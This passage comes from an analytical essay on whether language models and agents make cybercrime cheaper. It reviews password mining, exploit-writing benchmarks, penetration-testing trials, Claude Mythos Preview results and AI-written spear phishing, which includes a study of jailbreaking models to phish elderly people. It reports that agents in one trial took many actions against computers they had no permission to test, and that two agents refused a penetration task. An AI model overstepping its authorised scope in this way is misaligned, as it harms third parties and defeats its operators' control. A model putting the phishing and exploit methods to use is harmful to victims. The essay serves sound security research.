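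| | Conventional tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for all the emails | about $1.50 | roughly $60–100 |
| Passwords found | just over 300 | over 600 |
| Precision | just under 70% | over 95% |
| Average cost per password | about half a cent | about 10–17 cents |

The model is clearly the better tool, but whether it is worth using depends on what the additional passwords cost. The first 300 cost $1.50. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model is worth its higher price only if a password brings in more than $0.40, somewhat above the $0.20 to $0.33 implied by the table's rounded figures. For credit card numbers, the break-even value was $4.48, presumably because the model found fewer additional ones. Below those values, a criminal with access to both tools would do better with the old software, so the model would add nothing to this crime.

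Both figures exclude the cost of weeding out false finds, so they don't account for the model's better precision. A criminal might pay extra for that precision if it made the list usable without checking. Carlini and colleagues also warn that people emailed passwords far more often in Enron's day, so the break-even values probably don't apply to modern mailboxes. With fewer passwords per mailbox, each one would cost more to find with either tool.

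It is hard to say whether stolen passwords are usually worth more than 40 cents. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives an old price of $100 to $180 per thousand hacked computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents for a whole machine. At such prices, the more expensive tool would lose money on typical victims. A password to a company's payment system is worth much more, so the model's advantage would be greatest against victims who were already worth some individual attention.

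The gap between the tools widened on less tidy data. Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of documents and found that the conventional tool did about as well in French or German as in English. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found only 21 passwords, whereas the model's results varied by no more than 6% across languages. In scanned government files, some handwritten, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, while conventional text recognition followed by the leak-prevention tool found 142.

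Some tasks had no conventional alternative. When asked to describe the people each employee wrote to, one model correctly inferred that an employee was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. A keyword search can't do this reliably because the evidence lay in the tone and content of many messages. Only the most capable model tested could do it, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per employee.

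Being able to do something new didn't make it profitable, however. In another test, a model searched a million random images from the web for sensitive financial documents and found 12. At about a cent per image, each document cost over $800 to find.

### Prices in 2026

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Carlini and colleagues priced the password search for two cheap models. One was GPT-4o mini, which cost 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). In late 2026, OpenAI listed its cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents and 50 cents, or half that at discounted rates.

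If the new model processed the same number of tokens and found the same passwords, the search would cost 17% to 33% less at the standard price. The break-even value would fall to roughly 27 to 33 cents for a password and $3.00 to $3.70 for a card number, and the discount would halve these figures. The newer model would probably find more, which would lower the break-even values further. The conventional tool would still be over ten times cheaper, and the choice between them would depend on what the extra passwords were worth.

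Prices for harder tasks have fallen much faster. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Luna, the company's cheapest model at the time, matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Luna's listed prices are at most half of GPT-5.6 Luna's. If the 6% figure held for the blackmail search, the cost would drop from several thousand dollars to a few hundred at most, or perhaps a dollar or two per employee. This estimate extrapolates from a seller's general claim, and a cheap model might be worse at drawing conclusions from a whole mailbox. But it suggests that falling prices matter most for work that conventional software can't do.

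Even at today's prices, using a model to personalise each message is too expensive for the cheapest mass attacks. Herley based his estimate of what a spammer could afford on an experiment in which 72% of people fell for targeted phishing messages and 16% for generic ones. If personalising spam raised its yield by the same factor of 4.5, it would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of an email. GPT-6 Luna would charge $0.0001, five times that limit, to write a 150-word message of about 200 tokens. The discounted price would still be over the limit, even without the cost of reading about the recipient. A spammer with such low returns does better to have a model write one message and send it to everybody, which is build-time use and costs almost nothing. Fraud that earns more per message can easily cover the cost of personalisation.

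### Cashing out, hosting and competition

Cheaper searching does not lead directly to more crime, although the value equation makes it look that way, because attackers have other costs. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a study of a laboratory prototype, puts the model's fee at about $0.70 per attack and argues that smaller victims, once not worth the trouble, could become profitable. But the fee leaves out the cost of getting into the computer and of collecting the money afterwards. If a criminal spends $200 on those, cutting the model's fee from 70 cents to 7 cents barely changes the total.

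Herley thought collecting the money was usually the hard part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and send it on irreversibly. A mule can make one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* therefore argues that recruiting mules, not stealing passwords, is what limits this business. That would explain why stolen logins reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

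Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang steals 1,000 bank passwords a month but has only enough money mules to empty 50 accounts. Using an agent to steal twice as many passwords would add nothing to the gang's income, but using one to pick out the 50 richest accounts might add a lot. So when cashing out is the bottleneck, agents could still increase losses by helping criminals choose their victims. They could also help with cashing out itself, which involves much of the tedious office work that Hughes and colleagues describe. Herley's theory doesn't show how much of that work criminals have actually handed over to agents, so that has to be judged from evidence from their forums.

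Hosting is another cost that better programming doesn't remove. Criminals need servers, internet addresses and accounts that providers won't shut down immediately, and mass attacks attract attention because of their size. Herley thought the sellers of such services probably kept much of the money in cybercrime. If agents led more people to take up fraud, demand for hosting and money mules would push up their prices until some newcomers gave up.

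Competition also reduces profits, because criminals with the same tools find the same opportunities. This doesn't necessarily reduce the harm to victims. If ten gangs split the money that one gang would have taken, the victims lose just as much, and the gangs may well attack more people as they compete.

A thief who finds a flaw in a smart contract can take the money directly, because smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency without human involvement. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had two agents examine 2,849 recent contracts in a simulation. The agents found two previously unknown flaws worth $3,694 in total. The cheaper agent cost $3,476 to run, which left a profit of $109 per flaw before counting the cost of anyone's time.

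Most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, so the bottleneck here was finding victims, and better models reduce that cost. In past thefts, the amount stolen had depended mainly on how much the contract held, not on how complex the contract or the attack was. These sums are public, so a thief can see in advance which contracts are worth attacking. The agents also had competition, since four days after they found one of the flaws, an actual thief used it to take about $1,000.

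Cryptocurrency has also weakened part of Herley's argument. He considered ransomware only a possible strategy, one that worked best on people without good backups. By 2025, according to *Ransomware 3.0*, the average payout exceeded $2 million. Carlini and colleagues cite Bitcoin as a recent technology that changed the economics of malicious software, because it made illegal payments easier. Victims who pay in cryptocurrency make the transfer themselves, and no bank can reverse it. Better programming contributed little to that shift, which suggests that a tool that helps attackers collect money can add more harm than one that helps them break in.

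Cheap models also let attackers afford more failures. *Failure got cheap*, a 2026 blog post by lucavauda, argues that the number of attempts now matters more than the choice of target. If an attempt costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, then 1,000 independent attempts cost $20,000 and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The post points out that attempts are often not independent, since agents can learn from earlier ones, and that repetition doesn't help with a step that always fails. Repetition also does little for a step with limited capacity, such as moving money through mules.

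None of these financial limits protects people from attackers who don't want money. Stalkers, saboteurs and spies succeed once they get in, without having to turn that access into money. A fall in the cost of attacking individuals could therefore lead more directly to harm from these attackers.

### Well-resourced states

Carlini and colleagues left governments out of their analysis. They thought states attempting sophisticated attacks already had all the resources they needed. They also thought the models of early 2025 were unlikely to help such states much, because the models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

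The second reason no longer holds. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Mythos Preview on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The researchers work for Anthropic, which made the model. Developers had already fixed the flaws, and the model received both the vulnerable version and the fix. It built exploits that took full control of that component for 21 of the flaws. No other model tested with the same standard software built such an exploit. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that two human specialists had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

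The first reason holds up better, but only with respect to money. A state can easily pay for models, as it could for hackers, but skilled people are harder to get. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes advanced exploits for phones and browsers as scarce specialist goods that sell for millions of dollars. It warns against assuming that their price will fall to the cost of running a model, since turning a possible flaw into a dependable exploit takes much more work. As long as such exploits are scarce, even a state that never lacked money benefits from producing more of them with the same staff. It could attack more targets at once, or use an exploit on someone who was not previously worth the risk of defenders discovering it.

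## Hacking experiments with agents, conventional tools and people

Experiments that give the same hacking tasks to agents, conventional programs and people can show how much of a skilled attacker's work an agent replaces. It matters whether the agent is compared with programs or with people, because an agent can outperform scripts and scanners, which helps beginners, without extending what experts can do.

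### Before language models

In August 2016, seven computer systems spent more than eight hours hacking one another in Las Vegas in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the contest for fully automatic systems. The systems had to find flaws in programs that nobody had analysed before, patch them, and find their opponents' weaknesses before the opponents did (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem won, and its builders received $2 million.

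None of the systems contained a language model. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes a system built for a later contest, they used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution works out mathematically what input would make a program reach a particular point. So conventional software could already find, exploit and patch some flaws without supervision, which supports the sceptic's first premise.

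But the support is narrow. The target programs ran on a simplified computer system made for the contest. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that even there, the machines exploited only 20 of the 87 flawed programs. When the organisers of a leading hacking tournament invited Mayhem to play against human teams, the DARPA manager in charge said that any result except last place "would be shocking". Specialists also built all seven systems, so the contest doesn't show what someone with ordinary programming skill could automate.

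DARPA ran a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source software for flaws, each with $50,000 to spend on language models. All seven still ran fuzzers. The top five also had models look for flaws and write the inputs that proved them. The other two left this to fuzzers and used models in supporting roles.

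The ranking suggests that the models helped, but the teams differed in many other ways, and a patch earned more points than proof of a flaw. Every system entered used a language model, so the contest can't show how much the models added. The fourth-placed team used models to build its system as well as at run time, with AI writing more than 90% of the code.

### GPT-4 against two scanners

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) compared an agent with conventional tools in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They reproduced 15 publicly known flaws from real software in a closed test environment. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 received the public description of each flaw and had five attempts to exploit it. It exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. Nine other models and two free scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none.

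The scanners' score of zero is limited evidence of how much the agent adds. Several of the flaws were in software the scanners aren't designed to examine, so Fang and colleagues couldn't run them on it. They also say that neither tool can exploit flaws by itself. The agent was also given descriptions of the flaws, which a scanner can't read. Without the descriptions, the agent identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of the 15.

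The agent's attempts cost $3.52 each on average, and 40% succeeded, so each success cost $8.80. The researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. No expert attempted the tasks, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the paper's conclusion in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), objecting that working exploits for these flaws were already public. The agent could search the web, so it might have found and adapted an existing exploit instead of working one out. Most of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised exploits for those, but it could still have looked them up.

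Fang and colleagues compared the agent with an expert who writes each exploit from scratch. By that standard, an agent that does the job for $8.80 replaces scarce skill. Rohlf compared it with a person who downloads a published exploit and adapts it, in which case the agent mostly saves that person some time. Rohlf's baseline is the right one for judging what agents add to ordinary programming skill, because a person with that skill can already use and adapt published tools. His objection therefore removes most of the support this experiment seemed to give to the idea that agents put new attacks within reach.

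The agent still saves some work. With only 91 lines of code, it handled 13 quite different flaws, whereas a person would have had to find an exploit for each, check that it was genuine and get it running. That could matter a great deal to somebody who attacks many different systems, but the size of the saving is unknown because nobody timed a person doing the same work.

The follow-up *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) addressed part of the problem by withholding the descriptions. A group of cooperating GPT-4 agents exploited 42% of a new set of flaws within five attempts and 18% on the first, while ZAP and Metasploit again exploited none. This is better evidence that agents outperform scanners running unattended, but it doesn't show how the agents compare with a person who runs the same scanners and follows up the results, as professionals do.

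### People with chatbots

Meta ran one of the first trials with people in 2024, before releasing its model Llama 3 405B. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour trying to break into a test system using a search engine. They then spent another hour on a different challenge using a search engine and the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither the experts nor the novices gained significantly from the model.

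Search engine access makes this a more realistic baseline than no help. But everyone worked without the model first and with it second, so any effect of practice or tiredness can't be separated from the effect of the model. The novices were also technical staff who could use a Linux terminal, so they were closer to people with ordinary programming skill than to complete beginners. A one-hour trial with 62 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

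A larger trial corrected the main fault. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI. The research organisation RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which wanted to know whether AI helps attackers below expert level. Participants attempted three chains of tasks, each ending in a complete attack. The AI group could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

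AI made little difference to whether people completed a whole chain, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, completion rates were 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences could also be due to chance.

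The novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots gave beginners some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, more than a steady advantage on every task. Half the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up questions, so the results describe chatbots with safeguards in place. A criminal using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

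These results supported the sceptical argument as it applied to chatbots in late 2025. A beginner using a chatbot could get started faster but usually still couldn't carry out a difficult attack.

### The same challenges with agents

A month after its first report, RAND published a second with considerably different results, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

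The retest had no human participants, so it didn't measure uplift directly. But hardly anyone in the first trial had completed the harder chains, so the agent's success implies a very large gain for a beginner who can install it and follow its progress. The retest can't show how much of the improvement came from using newer models and how much came from letting them run commands themselves instead of advising a person who had to type them in.

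One model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the reported times and costs may be somewhat lower than a fresh start would have required. The targets had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

The retest bears on the second premise of the sceptical argument, that would-be offenders have the skill or can buy it. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code that better programmers had written, even for known flaws. An agent can write such code on request. This adds little when a free, reliable exploit is already online, but it matters more when the available code doesn't fit the target or nobody has published any.

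### Agents against professionals

Professional hackers are much harder to beat than beginners. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents with ten professional penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The target was a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. The team tested several existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs several others. They scored findings by severity and technical difficulty.

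The better of two versions of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and came second overall. The other version, which used GPT-5, beat five. Most of the existing agents did far worse. GPT-5 beat only two professionals when run in OpenAI's Codex and none in another agent, so the same model's ranking varied widely with the software around it. Two agents refused the task, and one stalled early on.

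This experiment also helps to show what agents add beyond scanners. The weaker agents mostly reported flaws that an ordinary scanner would find, while ARTEMIS found and exploited more complex ones. The professionals used scanners too, and the best of them checked the output carefully by hand. ARTEMIS was therefore competing with people who already had conventional tools, a much harder test than the one Fang and colleagues set.

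Lin and colleagues emphasise that one version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, but that version ranked in the middle of the field. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours at these rates, the cost per valid finding is roughly $30 for the cheap version, $66 for the expensive one and $87 for the average professional. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the research team member who watched them throughout and the cost of checking false reports. Only 55% of the cheap version's reports were valid, compared with 82% of the expensive one's, while eight of the ten professionals reported nothing false.

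The agents and people also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS overlooked because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load its page. When Lin and colleagues gave the agent hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests it was better at exploiting flaws than at noticing them.

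The study was too small for statistical tests, and the university's IT staff, who knew about it, let through actions they would normally have blocked. It shows that a good agent could match professionals at finding weaknesses in ten hours on a real network, but not that the agent could have done so unnoticed.

### Testers with and without an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the three-way comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with an agent. Everyone had eight hours, the same test network and a computer running Kali, a version of Linux that comes with standard hacking tools. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused such work. They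 also ran the agent once by itself.

| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Runs with findings in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Average number of actions against forbidden targets | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The people without it still had scanners and published tools, so this is good evidence that the agent adds to what a human tester can do with conventional automation. The gain was also large, with a median score of 56.5 with the agent and 13 without it. Serious flaws accounted for most of the difference in average scores.

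However, the highest score in the trial, 158, went to somebody working without AI and was about twice the agent's. This single result can't show whether that person would have done even better with AI. People without AI also made 16 findings that nobody in the other group made, 11 of them serious.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents together get further into a network than either does alone. The evidence that they do better than unaided people is convincing, but the evidence that they do better than the agent alone is weak, because the agent had only one run. That run produced no findings in the internal network, and seven of the 20 people with AI help also got none. Even if the agent alone had the same chance of success as people with AI help, a single run would fail about a third of the time.

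The trial provides a rare measure of how closely people supervise an agent. The 20 people with the agent intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight and a half minutes each, and slightly more than half of these interventions were replies to the agent's questions or reports. One person working this way couldn't run hundreds of attacks at once. But the agent alone found more weaknesses than the average person did while supervising it, so an attacker who cares only about the number found may not need to supervise closely.

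The supervised agents also took far more actions against computers that the participants had no permission to test. Four people accounted for 87% of those actions, but 15 of the 20 people with the agent targeted such a computer at least once, compared with two of those without. This is a serious problem for professionals bound by a contract but matters less to criminals, although careless activity gives defenders more to notice.

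Studies disagree about who gains most from AI. RAND's estimates for chatbots suggested that novices gain most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in NeuroGrid, a hacking contest in November 2025, the gains went to stronger teams and weaker teams did worse. The contest was larger, with 120 teams using agents and 958 without. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed in skill, preparation or commitment, so the results can't establish what effect the agents had.

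*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers one reason why beginners might gain less. Some novices in a live contest kept asking the AI for new answers, hoping one would work. This approach worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. Others asked the AI to explain things, persisted when an approach failed, and solved problems they couldn't have solved otherwise. If later agents can check their own answers and recover from mistakes, these differences between users should matter less, as the RAND retest suggests.

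Professionals working without language models are also becoming a less realistic baseline. In a survey that accompanied the trial by Yu and colleagues, 95% of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used language models for it in the previous year. The respondents came from online security communities and personal contacts, so the share among all testers may be lower.

### Claude Mythos Preview

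The largest jump in measured ability came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview as a formal benchmark, it produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox.

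Cheng and colleagues report a similar difference on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software, tested with a two-hour limit and some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The benchmark's designers estimate that about 65% of the flaws can lead to a full exploit, so Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 27% of the possible cases and Opus 4.6 in fewer than 3%.

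These results compare each model with the company's previous one, so they show how quickly agents improved in a few months but not what either model adds to scripts or experts. Other results in the same reports give some idea of what the models add to scripts and to experts.

The strongest evidence that agents add something to conventional tools comes from flaws that years of automated testing had missed. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that developers and researchers have fuzzed heavily, and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and also turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the fair price is that of the whole search. Carlini and colleagues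 didn't test what extra fuzzing would have found for the same money.

The evidence on beginners is striking but informal. Engineers at Anthropic without formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to take control of a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Scanners and published tools offer nothing comparable for unknown flaws. But Carlini and colleagues don't report how often such requests failed, and engineers at an AI company aren't typical beginners.

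Agents' clearest advantage over human experts is the time they save. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an independent test on a simulated company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

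AISI estimated the 20-hour figure rather than measuring it. A study by Lyptus Research, by contrast, tested ten professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study found that Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. If AISI's estimate is right, the attacks Mythos Preview completed would take experts several times as long, though it completed fewer than half of its attempts.

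AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site. A later version completed that simulation in three of ten attempts, so the limits found in such tests can disappear within months.

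### Finding flaws and fixing them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding flaws in software from turning a known flaw into a working exploit, two abilities that the Mythos announcement had presented together. An attacker who wants to use an undiscovered flaw needs both.

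Epoch AI judged the advance in exploit writing to be real and large. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some observers had thought the two models were equal, partly because a few tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

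The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Much of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to the model so they could secure their own software. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. One partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

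But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this suspicion. Its developers had reportedly used several AI scanners already, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, along with four false positives. The lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools.

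Mythos Preview found flaws in heavily fuzzed software such as FFmpeg, but hardly any in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. The model may therefore have a large advantage over conventional tools but only a small one over earlier AI. Curl is only one program, and among the most thoroughly checked in the world, so this comparison can't settle the question.

Epoch AI thinks the main practical improvements in finding flaws are fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both could save a lot of work. In the 2025 test of browser extensions, most reports were false and people had to check them all. If a model can build a working exploit, the exploit proves that the flaw is real. This would help an attacker with few skilled staff at least as much as it would help a defender.

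The 2024 conclusion that marginal risk was low no longer holds for the best models. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on who gets these models first and how quickly they act. Carlini and colleagues point out that people once feared fuzzers would help attackers, and that fuzzers are now an essential defensive tool. They expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, but think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime.

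Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, in part because people checked the reports before sending them on. Human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, so they could perhaps relax some of this checking, but developers still have to write, test and distribute each patch.

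Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what was wrong with it. Turning that flaw into an exploit used to take skilled people weeks. Of 25 such cases that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them by itself. Rohlf's objection is much weaker here, because attackers are less likely to find a ready-made exploit for a newly fixed flaw. An attacker would still have to find vulnerable computers, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but people who delay an update for a month can no longer assume that writing an exploit will take that long.

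## Studies of phishing, scams and propaganda

Long before language models, mailing software filled in templates with names from a list and sent them to millions of people, and scripted accounts reposted the same slogans and liked one another's posts. A model adds to this only if it writes a better template, writes a separate message for each person, or replies to people who answer.

### Automated spear phishing

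Spear phishing uses messages tailored to a particular person or small group. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 people from universities. The participants had signed up for a study of marketing emails and named their university and field. The researchers divided them at random into groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked a link.

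The first group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had edited until email programs stopped blocking it. The second received an email from human experts offering research work. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and composed and sent a message without human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct them before they were sent.

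| | Ordinary spam | Human experts | AI alone | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Working time assumed per recipient | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | about 4 min |
| Estimated profit per hour | –$4 | –$2 | $95 | $37 |

The AI's 54% was 42 percentage points higher than the 12% for conventional mass mail and the same as the human experts' 54%. With groups of only 25, however, a real gap of 20 points between the AI and the experts could easily have gone undetected.

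The experts sent the same email to all 25 people in their group, and it worked because students and researchers are often interested in research jobs. This template, written by someone who knew the audience, did as well as 25 individually researched messages, so much of the AI's advantage over spam may come from choosing a suitable topic. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

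The tool's clearest advantage was that it saved labour. The researchers did the same research and writing by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person, while the tool's model fees were about four cents per email. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Participants had supplied details that made them easier to find, and a criminal might not have those details.

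The profit estimates start with the expected income per email: the click rate times the chance that a click leads to a payment times the size of the payment. For the AI alone, this is 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. The estimates then subtract running costs and the worker's time, valued at the average Russian wage. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often clicks lead to payments in fraud, so they used a 2.35% rate from legitimate marketing. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which makes all the profit estimates too high.

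Building the tool would cost about $16,000 in labour. To recover that, a criminal would have to email about 10,000 people at the 2.35% rate, about 54,000 at the lowest rate in the marketing data (0.6%), or fewer than 3,000 at the highest (7.9%).

These estimates understate the profitability of conventional phishing. They count 30 minutes of work for every recipient of the experts' email, although one email served the whole group. Dividing the 30 minutes among 25 people gives 1.2 minutes each, which changes the experts' result from a loss of $2 an hour to a profit of about $81, not far below the AI's $95. The estimates also count 15 minutes per recipient for mass mail, which nobody spends. If the time spent on the spam template is negligible, each recipient brings in about $0.36 after costs, compared with $1.58 for the AI. A fourfold gain per recipient is still large, but much smaller than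 the headline claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), repeats that claim.

### A trial with 7,700 people

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on about 7,700 employees of a German university. The test was part of the university's security training, and staff knew that fake phishing emails would arrive at some point.

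| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Same message for everyone, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Same message for everyone, written by a model | 3.7% |
| Separate message for each recipient, written by models | 10.0% |
| Separate message for each recipient, written by a person | 24.2% |

Having a model write the template did not raise the click rate. Personalisation did, by a factor of 2.7 according to Czybik and colleagues. But they could personalise emails only for staff about whom a web search found something, and most of the generic emails went to staff with no such information online. About 600 people who did have information online also received generic emails, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

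The gain nearly vanished for the people with the most information online. Of these, 6.3% clicked on personalised emails, compared with 5% to 6% for generic ones. The models' emails to these people kept fewer details from their profiles and drifted further from the profiles' topics. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails and asked what they would do. Each additional level of workplace detail raised the odds of saying they would click by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers are only a rough guide to how they would respond to real ones.

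The skilled person who wrote individual emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as the models. This doesn't really contradict the earlier trial, because the experts there wrote one email for the whole group. Czybik and colleagues also used fairly small models that ran on their own hardware. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a brief test, so a criminal with a stronger model would probably narrow the gap.

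The human expert spent seven minutes on each target. At the Russian wage in Heiding and colleagues' analysis, that costs about 64 cents per email, or $2.60 per click. The models' emails cost 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. A criminal with thousands of addresses would therefore do better with the models, though it would still make sense to write the email personally when trying to get into a single valuable account. Cheap personalisation thus falls between the scalable and targeted attacks that Herley described.

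Czybik and colleagues' phishing program called its models in a fixed order, which is narrow run-time use. Heiding and colleagues' phishing tool used an agent only for web research, where the model kept searching until it had enough information. The remaining steps followed a set sequence.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent one to three model-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked at least once. Nobody received a human-written scam, so the trial shows that model-written emails can fool older people but not how they compare with human-written ones. The click rate per email was 4.5%, close to the rate for generic mail at the German university, though the two groups of people are hardly comparable.

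### Long scam conversations

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks befriending somebody online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Scripts help, but no conventional program can keep up such a conversation, so people have had to do it.

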